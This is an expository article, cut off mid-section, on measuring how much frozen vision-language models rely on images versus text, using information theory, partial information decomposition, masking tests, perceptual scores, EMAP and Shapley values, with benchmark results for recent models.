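# Measuring How Much Vision-Language Models Rely on Images and on Text Without Changing or Retraining Them

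## What is measured, and how much access it takes

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text in reply. The standard test is visual question answering, in which the model answers questions about pictures and evaluators count how often it is right. This count doesn't distinguish answers based on the picture from good guesses based on the wording of the question. Some methods, most of them from information theory, are designed to estimate how much a model relies on the image and how much on the text. They work on a frozen model, meaning a trained model whose weights and architecture don't change during the measurement.

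*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to identify the state of Massachusetts on a map and pick it from a list of options. The model could answer from the image alone, if the outline suggests "Massachusetts" and it would give that name for almost any question about the map, or from the text alone, if it would choose Massachusetts from the list even with a blank picture. Or it could need both, using the outline to identify the state and the list to find the letter that stands for it. All four models tested answered correctly, so an evaluator who counts right answers would give them the same mark, even though the text made one of them, Gemma3, lean towards Vermont.

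### From image and question to answer probabilities

Most current models join three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The projector, usually a small network, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The model also splits the question into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. The language model receives the image and word vectors as one sequence and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position draw on the content of other positions, which is how information from the image can reach the words. At the end, an output map turns the state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called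 the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

For a multiple-choice question, the measurement requires only the probabilities of the options. Xiu and colleagues compute the probability the model assigns to each option as an answer, adjust for the option's length in tokens, and rescale the results to sum to one. If a model puts only two per cent of its probability on the four option letters combined, the rescaled numbers may still make it look confident. The study therefore substitutes an even split whenever the options together receive too little probability.

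### Uncertainty and information

Let V be the image, L the text and Y the model's answer. All three are random variables because the question is drawn at random from a benchmark. The quantities below are therefore averages that describe how a model behaves over a set of questions. On their own, they are not enough to determine how it reached any particular answer.

The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer before one has seen either input:

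H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the unit is the bit. If a model chooses each of four letters equally often, H(Y) is 2 bits. If it always chooses A, H(Y) is zero. Conditional entropy, H(Y|V), is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the image. Mutual information is the difference between the two. The same quantity, as *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) writes it out for continuous variables, is an average log-ratio, which for discrete ones becomes a sum:

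I(V;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|V) = Σ p(v,y) log₂ [ p(v,y) / (p(v) p(y)) ]

The ratio compares how often an image and an answer occur together with how often they would do so if they had nothing to do with each other. When they are independent the ratio is always one, its logarithm is zero, and so is the information. For image and text together the definition is the same, with both inputs in the condition:

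I(V,L;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|V,L)

Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has two questions, each with options A and B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 on one question and B a probability of 0.9 on the other. Averaged over the two questions, each option has a probability of 0.5, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The uncertainty remaining on each question is 0.469 bits, so the inputs carry 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the answer. If the model had given A a probability of 0.9 on both questions, the inputs would have carried no information about the answer, even though each answer had a high probability.

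Conditional mutual information measures what the image adds for someone who already has the text:

I(Y;V|L) = H(Y|L) − H(Y|V,L)

The chain rule I(V,L;Y) = I(L;Y) + I(Y;V|L) splits the total information that the image and text provide about Y into what the text provides alone and what the image then adds.

The remaining classical quantity, co-information, asks whether the image becomes more or less informative once the text is there:

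I(V;L;Y) = I(V;Y) − I(Y;V|L) = I(V;Y) + I(L;Y) − I(V,L;Y)

The value is positive when image and text overlap in the information they carry about the answer, and negative when they carry more together than the sum of what each carries separately. Papers that call this quantity "interaction information" differ on its sign. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reverses the sign given here, while Xiu and colleagues keep it.

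Negative values of co-information troubled people for a long time, since it is hard to see what negative information could be. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, argued that the problem arises because co-information combines two effects with opposite signs, and proposed separating them.

### The four parts

Their proposal is the partial information decomposition, or PID. It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts, none of which can be negative. Redundancy (R) is information about the answer that image and text each carry. Vision-unique information (U_V) is what only the image carries, and language-unique information (U_L) is what only the text carries. Synergy (S) is available only from image and text together. The parts have to add up to the classical quantities:

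I(V,L;Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

I(V;Y) = R + U_V

I(L;Y) = R + U_L

I(V;L;Y) = R − S

The last line explains the puzzle about signs, since co-information is negative whenever synergy exceeds redundancy. It also shows that a co-information of zero means only that redundancy and synergy are equal, so both could be absent or both could be large.

Subtracting the text's share from the total gives I(Y;V|L) = U_V + S. The image therefore adds both the information that only it carries (U_V) and the information that arises from combining it with the text (S). Any method that removes the image and measures the loss captures both, and a single number for the loss cannot separate them.

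Four identities for four unknowns would seem to settle the matter, but they are not independent. Add the lines for I(V;Y) and I(L;Y), subtract the line for the total, and the line for co-information drops out. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, make the point directly: three equations relate four quantities, so a definition of any one of them fixes the rest. Until somebody supplies that definition, one number stays free. Choose a value for R and the others follow:

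U_V = I(V;Y) − R

U_L = I(L;Y) − R

S = R − I(V;L;Y)

No part can be negative, so R is at most the smaller of I(V;Y) and I(L;Y), and at least the co-information. These limits sometimes determine R exactly and sometimes leave a wide range of possible values.

### Toy cases in bits

In the simplest case, both inputs carry the same bit. A picture shows a traffic light that is red or green with equal probability, the text states the colour, and the question is whether cars may go. Either input alone determines the answer, so I(V;Y), I(L;Y) and I(V,L;Y) are all 1 bit. Neither input adds information once the other is known, so U_V, U_L and S are all zero and R is 1 bit.

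The opposite case is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the answer depends on whether two bits agree or differ. A multiple-choice test with shuffled options has this structure. Suppose the map shows Massachusetts or Vermont, the list puts Massachusetts first or second, and all four combinations are equally likely. The correct letter is A if the map shows the state listed first, and B otherwise. Somebody who sees only the map or only the list cannot tell which letter is correct, but somebody who sees both can. Hence I(V;Y) = I(L;Y) = 0 and I(V,L;Y) = 1, and the identities leave only S = 1.

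When a model recognises the state in the picture and then looks up its letter, the decomposition counts this as synergy, because the letter means nothing without the list. Vision-unique information can therefore come out small on such tests even for a model that most people would say relies on the picture. A second worked example in Xiu and colleagues, about how a car and a window in a photograph relate to each other, fits this reading. With the text masked, all four models had a probability of 0.25 for each of the four letters. The example is only suggestive, because their rule for low-probability cases would also produce an even split.

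AND is harder. Suppose the text states whether a traveller has a ticket and the picture shows whether the gate is open, each with even odds and independently of the other. The traveller can board only if both conditions hold, so "yes" has a probability of one quarter, and H(Y) is 0.811 bits. Seeing a closed gate settles the answer as "no", while seeing an open gate leaves even odds, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The gate is open half the time, so the picture leaves 0.5 bits on average. This makes I(V;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311, and by symmetry I(L;Y) is the same. Image and text together determine the answer, so I(V,L;Y) = 0.811, and co-information is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189.

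The identities do not determine R in this case. If R is zero, each source has 0.311 bits of unique information and synergy is 0.189. If R is 0.311, neither source has unique information and synergy is 0.5. Griffith and Ho (2014), in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, reported that researchers agreed only that the redundancy lies between these two values. The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, one of several competing definitions, gives R = 0.311 and S = 0.5. They reason that picture and text have the same statistical relation to the answer, so a person making a decision that depends on the answer does equally well with either one, and neither has unique information.

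Two independent sources can still share information about the answer. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015) distinguishes two origins of redundancy. The sources may resemble each other, as in the traffic-light case, or the rule that produces the answer may create the overlap, as AND does. For example, a closed gate and a missing ticket are unrelated facts, but each rules out "yes".

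Another pair of cases shows that the gap in the equations is real. In both, the answer has four equally likely values, or two bits. In the case of separate bits, the image supplies one bit and the text the other. In the mixed case, the image and text both carry the same bit of the answer, and the other bit is the exclusive-or of a further bit in the image and a further bit in the text. The classical quantities are identical in the two cases, but the intuitive decompositions have nothing in common.

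| Case | I(V;Y) | I(L;Y) | I(V,L;Y) | R | U_V | U_L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same bit plus exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### A ceiling on every estimate

Information about an answer with K options cannot exceed log₂ K bits. Mutual information equals H(Y) minus the conditional entropy H(Y|V,L), which is never negative, so it is at most H(Y). H(Y) is in turn at most log₂ K, which it reaches when all options are equally likely. The limit is therefore 1 bit for a yes/no question, 1.585 bits for three options and 2 bits for four. It applies to the sum of the four parts of the decomposition, which is I(V,L;Y), and also to each part, because none is negative. If a model prefers certain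 letters, its H(Y) is below log₂ K, and the limit is that lower value.

The ceiling makes published numbers easy to check. It is 2 bits for a four-option test, so if a study reports 2.5 bits, either the estimate or the unit is wrong. Some software uses natural logarithms, which give results in nats, and the ceiling for four options is then 1.386 nats.

A short list of answers is also a convenient target because it keeps the measured information finite. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, warn that the information an internal representation retains about the image can be infinite when a deterministic encoder produces continuous outputs, which is normal in a frozen model.

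### Whose answer counts as the target

Y can be either the correct answer or the model's answer. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) developed estimators that accept either in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*. If Y is the correct answer, the decomposition describes the task by measuring how much of the solution lies in the picture, in the text or in their combination. It describes the model instead if Y is the model's answer.

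A model's accuracy does not determine how much information its answers carry from the image and text. A yes/no benchmark with the structure of exclusive-or has 1 bit of synergy. If a model answers "yes" to every question, its answers have zero entropy, so every part of its decomposition is zero, but its accuracy is still 50 per cent. A model that says "left" whenever an object is on the right, and "right" whenever it is on the left, gets every such question wrong, but its answers carry exactly as much information from the image as those of a model that gets every question right.

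The model's own answer is the appropriate target when studying what a model relies on, so Y refers to that answer from here on. Xiu and colleagues make the same choice. They compute all four parts without the correct answers, which they use only to report accuracy. High synergy therefore doesn't prove good performance, and experiments are needed to show whether the two go together.

### Five levels of access

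The measurements a researcher can make depend on what the model's owner lets them see or change. The levels below are ordered from least to most access, and each normally includes the ones before it.

| Access level | What the measurer can see or change | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The text of the reply | Accuracy with and without the image |
| Answer probabilities | The probability of each option or token | Estimates of entropy and mutual information |
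| Input embeddings | The vectors that enter the language model | Replacing one input by noise; using the vectors as V and L in a PID estimate |
| Hidden states | The vectors between layers | Reading a provisional answer at each layer |
| The computation itself | Attention and internal states during a run | Blocking or transplanting parts of the processing |

Answers alone can show whether a model relies on the image. The models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) answered 40 to 69 per cent of its base questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 per cent without it, so very few of those questions can be answered by guessing from the text. But accuracy measures only whether an answer was right. A model whose confidence drops from 95 to 55 per cent when the image is removed may give the same answer both times, and detecting that change requires access to the model's probabilities.

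Strictly, calculating I(L;Y) requires averaging the model's answer probabilities for a given text over all the images that could accompany it. Benchmarks rarely supply many images for one text, so researchers mask the image by replacing it with a blank, noise or another example's image, and treat the result as the answer "from the text alone". Xiu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study because masking puts the model in an unnatural situation.

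Their way of masking requires access to the embeddings. They average the picture vectors into one vector, V, and the word vectors into another, L. To mask an input, they replace all its vectors with random ones that have the same mean and spread in each dimension. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do much the same for models that take video and sound in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*. They say they work with embeddings because such models can't always be run without one of the two streams.

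With access to a model's internal states, researchers can examine the stages between input and output. The logit lens applies the model's final output map to the state of a middle layer, as if the model had to answer there. Xiu and colleagues left two of their models out of the main layer-by-layer comparison because the lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for them. Researchers who can also change the computation as it runs can block attention between chosen tokens to see what the model loses (attention knockout), or copy internal states from one run into another to see whether the answer changes (activation patching). These experiments give evidence about what causes an answer, not about how much information the inputs carry about it.

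Researchers often call their methods "model-agnostic", meaning that the methods apply to many architectures without a redesign. "Black-box" is a stronger claim, meaning that a method needs only the inputs and outputs available to any user. Xiu and colleagues call their pipeline model-agnostic, which is justified because they ran it on 26 models from 11 families without altering or retraining any of them. All 26 were open models with downloadable weights. The pipeline reads and overwrites embeddings, and its layer-by-layer part also reads hidden states, so it would not work in this form on a commercial service that returns only text.

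The estimation pipeline that Fang and colleagues call "training-free" leaves the model under study frozen but still involves training other networks. Both studies use an estimator from Liang and colleagues, which trains small neural networks on the model's embeddings and answer probabilities. Errors in the final numbers can therefore come from the estimator as well as from the masking.

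## Removing or swapping the image or the question

The simplest way to measure how much a model relies on the image is to ask the same question with and without the image and compare the results. Where answer probabilities are available, comparing them reveals changes that do not show up in accuracy.

Take a question with three options. With the image, the model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Without it, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model picks the same option both times, so its accuracy doesn't change. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the first prediction, p, lies from the second, q:

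D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The three options contribute 0.526, −0.129 and −0.050, which add up to about 0.35 bits. Exchanging p and q gives 0.52 bits, so the order matters. The prediction with the image normally comes first because it describes how the model answers in ordinary use.

### From the divergence to conditional mutual information

The average log-ratio that defines mutual information is itself a Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Wen and colleagues note. The conditional version is useful for a frozen model because it involves only the model's predictions. Fix a text l, let v range over the images that can accompany it, and average the predictions:

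p̄(y|l) = Σ p(v|l) p(y|v,l)

This is what a person who knows the text but not the image should expect the model to answer. H(Y|L) is the average of −log₂ p̄(y|l), and H(Y|V,L) is the average of −log₂ p(y|v,l). Their difference is the average of the log-ratio of the two predictions, so

I(Y;V|L) = average of D( p(y|v,l) ‖ p̄(y|l) )

with the average running over texts and images. The equality is exact.

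Most studies don't have p̄. They have q(y|l), the prediction for a blank image. For every answer, log(p/q) = log(p/p̄) + log(p̄/q). Averaged over images and answers, the first term gives I(Y;V|L). The second term doesn't depend on the image, so the averaging replaces p with p̄ and leaves the divergence between the averaged and the blank-image prediction:

average of D(p‖q) = I(Y;V|L) + average of D(p̄‖q)

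To see how large the extra term can be, suppose the question above comes with two equally likely images. The model assigns the answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 with one image, and 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15 with the other. The average prediction is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The two predictions diverge from it by 0.347 and 0.269 bits, so the image provides an average of 0.308 bits for this text. If a blank image produces the average prediction, the blank-image test also gives 0.308 bits. If it produces 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the test gives 0.708 bits, and the extra 0.4 bits come from how the model responds to the blank image.

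The blank-image figure is therefore an upper limit on how much the model relies on the image. When it is close to zero, the image makes almost no difference to the answers once the model has the text. A large figure is harder to interpret, because a model could give the same prediction for every real photograph and a different one for a grey rectangle. The figure would then be large even though the model doesn't use what the photographs show.

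Another problem is that I(Y;V|L) is zero by definition on a benchmark with only one image per question. The text already identifies the image, so the averaged prediction is the same as the prediction for that image.

### Blank, noisy and swapped images

Each way of hiding the image has side effects. Leaving it out shortens the input by removing the positions that image vectors normally fill. A grey image keeps those positions but is still a picture, and a model may describe it as one. Calibrated noise, which Xiu and colleagues use, has no recognisable content.

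A swapped image is a natural picture, and the average prediction over many swaps is close to p̄ when any image could go with any question. "Is there a dog?" fits almost any photograph. When a question fits only some photographs, such as "What is the woman on the left holding?", the average over arbitrary photographs differs from the average over suitable ones. The identity above holds for any comparison prediction, so a poor match to p̄ again makes the result too high.

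Swapping also introduces false evidence. In the traffic-light example from the previous section, the picture and the text both give the colour. If the picture is blank, the model can still answer from the text, so its answer doesn't change. If the picture shows green while the text says red, the answer may change, revealing an influence of the picture that the blank test missed. But this measures which input prevails when the two conflict, and such conflicts may be rare in ordinary use.

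Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, compared two replacements directly. They studied questions that come with two to six images and measured how much of the accuracy gained from all the images a model recovers from just one:

recovery = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

One study hid images by turning them grey, keeping their number, order and size the same, then repeated the test using images from other questions instead. On questions that an earlier audit had judged answerable from one image or from the text, the median recovery across 23 open models was 0.78 with grey images and 0.65 with swapped ones. On questions that require more than one image, the medians were 0.18 and 0.14, respectively. Every model recovered more on the first group under either replacement, so the comparison between the groups is reliable, but the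 exact values depend on how the images are hidden.

The study also shows that removing every image can miss questions that need only one. The audit and a filter covered 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks. Of these, 3.0 per cent could be answered from the text alone, and another 21.2 per cent could be answered with a single image.

Removing the question is less common. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, includes a test that keeps the image and the answer options but removes the question. A model that does well on this test may be choosing the option that best fits the image, or the one that looks most like a correct answer.

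### The objection to masked inputs

The main objection to all these tests is that they give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. If it learned from matching images and questions, its behaviour on a grey rectangle may be a poor guide to how it treats real images. The change in its answer then reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. In the derivation above, the effect of the unfamiliar input is part of D(p̄‖q).

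*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) provides evidence for the objection. It found that vision-language models given only text were badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave their answers did not match how often they were right, even where accuracy stayed fairly high. The study attributes this partly to the mismatch between training on image-text pairs and answering from text alone. Poor calibration is a bigger problem for divergences than for accuracy, because divergences are calculated from the probabilities themselves.

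The same objection applies to swapping. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that shuffling images creates a new data set in which image and text are independent. Some replacement images come from examples with the same correct answer and others from examples with a different one. The two groups affect accuracy in opposite directions, which an overall average hides.

No replacement removes the problem completely, but using several and reporting the spread of scores shows how much a result depends on the choice of replacement. A ranking of models that stays the same with every replacement is more trustworthy than any single score.

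### The perceptual score

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned swapping into a standard measure. The procedure is short:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the intact test set.
2. Give each question the image of a randomly chosen example, and measure accuracy again. The study averages over five such swaps per question.
3. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.
4. Divide by a scale factor, so that different tasks or models can be compared.

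One scale factor is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which adjusts for easy tasks. The other is the model's own accuracy, which keeps a stronger model from scoring higher just because it has more accuracy to lose. Repeating the same steps with swapped questions gives a score for the text.

LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019, answered 68.97 per cent of the questions in the VQAv2 benchmark correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.46 per cent with swapped images and 27.41 per cent with swapped questions. These drops give an image score of 32.5 points and a question score of 41.6 points before scaling. On counting questions, accuracy with swapped images was 14.55 per cent, below the 19.01 per cent the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The wrong images therefore probably misled the model on those questions,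 in addition to depriving it of the right ones.

The score was most useful in explaining why a training method called CSS had the best results on VQA-CP, a version of the benchmark in which the common answers differ between training and test. CSS answered 83.11 per cent of yes/no questions correctly, and 82.52 per cent with swapped images, so the images hardly mattered. Gat and colleagues suspected that the extra training examples CSS creates had helped only by shifting the balance of "yes" and "no" answers. They retrained an older method, LMH, with the same balance and without changing any image or question. Its overall accuracy rose from 52.23 to 57.54 per cent, close to the 57.89 per cent CSS achieved.

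The score's weakness is that it depends on correct answers. A model that uses the image but misinterprets it may answer incorrectly with both the right image and a different one, and the score for that example is then zero.

### EMAP and the additive part of a model

A model could use both the image and the text but only add together a separate score from each. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) proposes a test for this called empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). EMAP finds the sum of an image score and a text score that best approximates the model's outputs, then checks whether this approximation is less accurate than the model.

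Let f(v,l) be the model's scores for the possible answers before they become probabilities. For N examples, EMAP runs the model on all N² pairings of an image with a text, including pairings that never occur in the data. It averages the scores for each text over all images, and for each image over all texts. The approximation is

f̂(v,l) = (average for l) + (average for v) − (average over all pairs)

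Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function has a smaller total squared error over the N² pairs. The amount of computation grows quickly, since 500 examples require 250,000 pairings.

EMAP works as intended on exclusive-or. Let the score for "yes" be 1 when the two bits differ and −1 when they agree. Every average is zero, so the approximation is zero everywhere and can't do better than chance. For AND, let the score be 1 when the gate is open and the traveller has a ticket, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.5 for an open gate, 0.5 for a ticket, and zero for a closed gate or a missing ticket. The overall average is 0.25, so EMAP gives 0.75 when both conditions hold, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. Unlike with exclusive-or, every answer is still correct if the threshold is 0.5.

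If accuracy is unchanged under EMAP, adding separate contributions from the image and the text is enough to choose the right answers, but synergy may still be present. Hessel and Lee note that additive functions can represent 14 of the 16 possible rules for one image bit and one text bit, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. AND is one of those 14, yet it has 0.5 bits of synergy under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues.

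On real data, EMAP reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3 to 40.5 per cent on VQAv2 and from 60.3 to 41.0 on GQA, another set of questions about images. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4 and 18.1. LXMERT therefore relied heavily on combinations of image and text, though their separate contributions also helped. Surprisingly, on six of seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging sentiment or popularity, the best model lost essentially no accuracy, even though the papers introducing several of the data sets had stressed how picture and text work together. On the seventh it lost 2.4 points.

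EMAP was designed for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and it suits multiple-choice questions best. The objection to mismatched inputs also applies to EMAP, since nearly all of its N² pairs are mismatched.

### Shapley values and MM-SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who cooperate. For each player, they average what the player adds over every order in which the players could join. With the image and the text as the only players, there are two orders. Let w be the payoff for a given set of inputs. The image's share is

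φ_V = ½ [ w(V) − w(∅) ] + ½ [ w(V,L) − w(L) ]

and the text's share has V and L exchanged. The shares always add up to w(V,L) − w(∅).

Let the payoff be information about the answer in bits. On exclusive-or, neither input is worth anything alone and the two together are worth 1 bit, so each share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. When both inputs carry the same bit, each is worth 1 bit alone and adds nothing to the other, and each share is again 0.5. The general formula shows why:

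φ_V = ½ I(V;Y) + ½ I(Y;V|L) = U_V + ½ (R + S)

The shares split redundancy and synergy equally between the inputs, so a result of "50 per cent image, 50 per cent text" could come from a model that can answer from either input alone, one that needs both, or one that takes a separate fact from each.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, applied Shapley values to vision-language models at a finer level. The players are the words of the text and patches of the image, usually 16 patches. The payoff is the model's output, such as the probability that a caption matches a picture. They mask words with a special token and patches by setting the pixels to zero. Testing every combination of p words and patches would take 2^p runs, so they sample 2p + 1. When p is 32, they need 65 runs instead of more than four billion. They then add up the absolute Shapley values separately for text and image,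 and report each sum as a proportion of the total.

Parcalabescu and Frank abandoned accuracy partly because it can hide a model's use of the image even when the model answers correctly. Suppose a model correctly says that a caption about a cat doesn't match a picture of a dog. If the picture is deleted, the model still says no, since nothing matches, and a test based on accuracy would count the picture as irrelevant. Parcalabescu and Frank also hoped to explain a conflict in earlier work, where Gat and colleagues had found that models rely more on text and another group had found the opposite. Neither finding held generally in their own tests of six models. CLIP used the two inputs about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and the ALBEF models relied more on the text.

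MM-SHAP sums absolute values, so it counts two patches with shares of +0.3 and −0.3 as 0.6 for the image, even though together they have no net effect on the answer. The number of tokens can also affect the score, so MM-SHAP adjusts the number of patches to the length of the text.

Later work addressed both the length of the inputs and the hidden interaction. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) studied questions about videos with a version of the score that adjusts for length, using 5,000 sampled combinations per estimate. It found that models generally relied less on the video than on the question or the answer options. Adding answer options beyond the usual four or five increased the video's contribution.

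*MultiSHAP* (2025) extends the approach to interactions between image and text, and *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports image, text and interaction as separate terms. It also replaces masking with generated images and texts that differ from the original in ways meant to change the decision. For two players, the interaction term is

w(V,L) − w(V) − w(L) + w(∅)

This equals 1 bit for exclusive-or and −1 bit when both inputs carry the same bit, two cases that a plain Shapley split can't distinguish. But it is co-information with the sign reversed, or synergy minus redundancy (S − R), so for AND it gives 0.189 bits and understates the synergy.

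### Current models without the image

Recent tests on closed models mostly use plain accuracy again, and the results vary widely between benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks but left the prompts unchanged, including instructions to answer from the image. They report that four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average. The table shows their results for three of the benchmarks, converted from counts of correct answers to percentages, along with figures from *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test of specialist knowledge.

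| Benchmark | Model | With image (%) | Without image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 |
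| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 |
| KMMMU | Gemini-3-Flash | 45.2 | 20.4 |
| | GPT-5-Mini | 21.3 | 9.8 |

Asadi and colleagues claim that accuracy without images was in every case higher than the gain from adding images. By their own figures, this is not true of Gemini-3-Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA it scored 32.1 per cent without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9 per cent and gained 39.9 points.

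Dividing accuracy without images by accuracy with them also doesn't account for lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA have up to five options, so blind guessing scores about 20 per cent. On a yes/no benchmark it scores 50 per cent, so a model with 75 per cent accuracy with images would appear to keep two thirds of its performance without them, even if the text told it nothing. Most of the figures in the table are still well above chance. The MMMU-Pro result is especially informative because that benchmark was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve.

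Text-only accuracy is high on some other benchmarks and low on others. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7 per cent on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2 per cent on MMMU. In *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), whose questions require both visual detail and outside knowledge, average accuracy fell to about 5 per cent with the question alone, similar to the result in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 57.1 per cent with images. How well a model answers without the image therefore depends heavily on the questions, and a result from one benchmark doesn't describe the model in general.

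A model's accuracy without the image also depends on how the prompt describes the situation. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they removed the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the unannounced removal in 23 subject categories, higher with the request to guess in five, and equal in two. The researchers suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is present. The experiment doesn't test that mechanism, and the model answering more cautiously after being told the image was missing could also play a part.

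A model's explanation also can't establish whether it used an image. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time, according to an automated judge. It is harder to tell when a model has the image but ignores it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone can't show this directly, and compares answers with and without the image as an indirect test.

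One proposed remedy is to delete every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and kept only 23 to 26 per cent of the questions. Luck accounts for part of the loss, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49 per cent of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with images, below the 20 per cent expected by chance. This may be because the selection favours questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

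### Measuring through an interface that returns only text

The closed models in these tests run on their owners' servers. Some interfaces return probabilities for likely tokens along with the reply, and others return only text. This can differ between models from the same provider, so researchers have to check the exact model and settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Asadi and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface did not accept a temperature of zero for its reasoning models, and they used 1 for all models.

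A temperature of 1 is the right choice for estimating probabilities because it leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A temperature near zero returns almost the same answer every time, which hides the uncertainty. Sending the same question N times and dividing each option's count by N gives an estimate of that option's probability. Asadi and colleagues similarly asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose each missing medical image 200 times. If the true probability is 0.9, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.07 with 20 samples and 0.02 with 200.

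In models that reason before they answer, repeated sampling captures variation between attempts that token probabilities can miss. Once such a model has written out its reasoning, the probability of the final answer letter may be close to 1, even if another attempt would have led to a different letter.

Entropy estimates from a small sample are too low on average because rare answers often fail to appear. For K possible answers and N samples, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats, or that amount divided by 0.693 in bits. Adding this amount to the estimate corrects for the bias. With four options, the correction is 0.27 bits for 8 samples, 0.11 bits for 20 and 0.01 bits for 200. It is approximate and works poorly when N is small or some options are extremely unlikely. Accuracy has no such bias, so the eight samples per question in *MMGist* are not a problem for its purpose.

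The bias makes the image look more important than it is. I(Y;V|L) is H(Y|L) − H(Y|V,L). The first entropy can be estimated from samples pooled across images, but the second relies on the few samples for each image, so the bias lowers it more. If a model ignores the image completely, the true value of I(Y;V|L) is zero, but with ten images per question, four options and 20 samples per image, the uncorrected estimate is still about 0.1 bits on average.

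Another problem with measuring divergence from a blank image is that the estimate is infinite if an option appears in the samples with the original image but never in those with the blank one. Adding a small number to every count avoids this, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Comparing with the average over images also avoids it, because any option that appears for one image also appears in the average.

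Counting answers takes many calls to the model: 400,000 for a thousand questions in two conditions with 200 samples each. It also works only when answers repeat, as letters and short labels do, and two descriptions of the same photograph will rarely match word for word. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) instead masks objects in the image, converts each reply into a vector, and measures how similar it is to the original reply. This method needs only the text of the replies, but it yields a similarity score, and converting that into bits would take a probability model of the replies. Researchers with access to token probabilities can instead compare an open-ended answer one token at a time.

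## Open-ended answers, measured token by token

The calculations so far all sum over the short list of possible answers to a multiple-choice question. A caption or an explanation can have any length, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens alone. Nobody can sum over all of them or count how often each one recurs, which is why Xiu and colleagues restrict their decomposition to multiple choice.

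A language model writes one token at a time, so researchers can measure how much the image changes each token's probabilities and add up the results.

### The chain rule over tokens

Write the answer Y as a series of tokens Y₁, …, Y_T, the last of which marks the end, and let Y_<t stand for the tokens before position t. The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

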